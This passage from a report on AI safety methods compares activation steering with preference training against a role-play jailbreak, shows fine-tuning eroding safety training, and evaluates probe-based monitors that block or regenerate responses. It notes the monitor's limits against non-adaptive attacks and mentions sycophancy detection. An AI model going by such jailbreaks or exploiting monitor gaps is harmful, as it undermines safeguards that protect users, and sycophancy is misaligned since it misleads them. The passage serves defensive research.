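Steering also needs to be judged against ordinary safety training. Besides the monitoring experiment described earlier, Guan and colleagues compared three steering methods with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. The three were contrastive activation addition, steering along a probe's direction, and flow-based steering, which uses a learned transformation of the activations.

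They then fine-tuned each model on harmless instructions, as a company might when adapting it to a new task, and repeated the tests. The table gives averages over three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The jailbreak is the one that asks the model to play an amoral adviser.

| Method | Jailbreak success: before, after fine-tuning | Safe prompts refused: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.1%, 73.5% | 20.5%, 16.9% |
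| Preference training | 2.7%, 43.6% | 27.7%, 17.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7%, 73.9% | 21.7%, 16.4% |
| Probe direction | 40.9%, 73.5% | 20.3%, 16.4% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8%, 60.2% | 28.1%, 30.8% |

Preference training was by far the most effective method and improved with more data. Flow-based steering matched or beat it only in some tests on the smallest model with few, carefully filtered examples. The other two steering methods had little effect. However, harmless fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of preference training, and the success rate rose above that of the original, untrained models.

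Guan and colleagues next tested whether a monitor could make up for this loss. They ran each finished response from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct through the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and scored it with the rolling probe. If the score passed a threshold with a target false positive rate of 5%, they either replaced the response with a fixed refusal (blocking) or asked the model for a safe rewrite (regeneration). The success rates below are averages over two jailbreaks.

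| Version of the 14B model | Action | Jailbreak success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | None | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Preference-trained | Block | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Preference-trained, then fine-tuned | None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Preference-trained, then fine-tuned | Block | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Preference-trained, then fine-tuned | Regenerate | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Flow-steered, then fine-tuned | None | 63.9% | 11.6% |
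| Flow-steered, then fine-tuned | Block | 5.6% | 12.8% |

Blocking cut the fine-tuned model's jailbreak success from 50.0% to 4.2%. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 10.8% to 12.4%, or four more refusals in a test of 250 prompts. Regeneration added three. Regeneration worked less reliably on other models, presumably because the model has to write a good replacement, while blocking always returns the same stock refusal.

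The researchers also tried steering the flow-steered model more strongly when the detector fired. This didn't help consistently, and at some thresholds it made jailbreaks more successful, even though blocking was very effective with the same detector.

Blocking succeeded partly because of how the experiment was designed. The probe read a separate model that the fine-tuning had not changed, so it did not have to cope with the changes that fine-tuning made to the 14B model's activations. Using a separate model also removes the savings in computation that make probes attractive. Text classifiers worked about as well as the probe for triggering a block. On a preference-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, blocking on an alarm from either the probe or Qwen3Guard cut the success rate of the amoral-adviser jailbreak from 18.5% to 2.2%. The attacks did not adapt to the monitor, and the system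 withheld each response until it was complete, a delay that users of a live chatbot would notice.

### Why detecting a state doesn't correct it

A direction that separates good cases from bad ones can work for a probe but fail for steering, because steering requires a direction that the later layers use to determine what the model writes. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. But if refusal depends only on how the later layers use the first number, adding 10 × (0, 1) to the activation raises the probe's score by 10 without changing whether the model refuses.

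This may be why steering along a probe's direction had so little effect in Guan and colleagues' work. A clearer case is Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy probe on Gemma's residual stream, which detected sycophancy almost perfectly but didn't help with steering. Even a direction that does influence the output may also affect other things, as Phi-3 Mini's maths scores show.

Correction also needs a better answer to replace the bad one. For a jailbreak, the operator can write the refusal in advance. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored. When the model is being sycophantic, it often has the better answer, so asking again without the user's opinion may recover it.

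A builder should therefore test the action separately from the detector, on correct replies as well as faulty ones. If p is the share of alarms that are real, f the share of faulty replies that the action fixes, and b the share of good replies that it spoils, the action improves more replies than it harms only if

p × f > (1 − p) × b.

Suppose regeneration fixes 30% of faulty replies and spoils 10% of good ones. If 60 of 100 alarms are real, it fixes 18 replies and spoils 4. If only 10 are real, it fixes 3 and spoils 9, so users would be better off if the system only logged the alarms.
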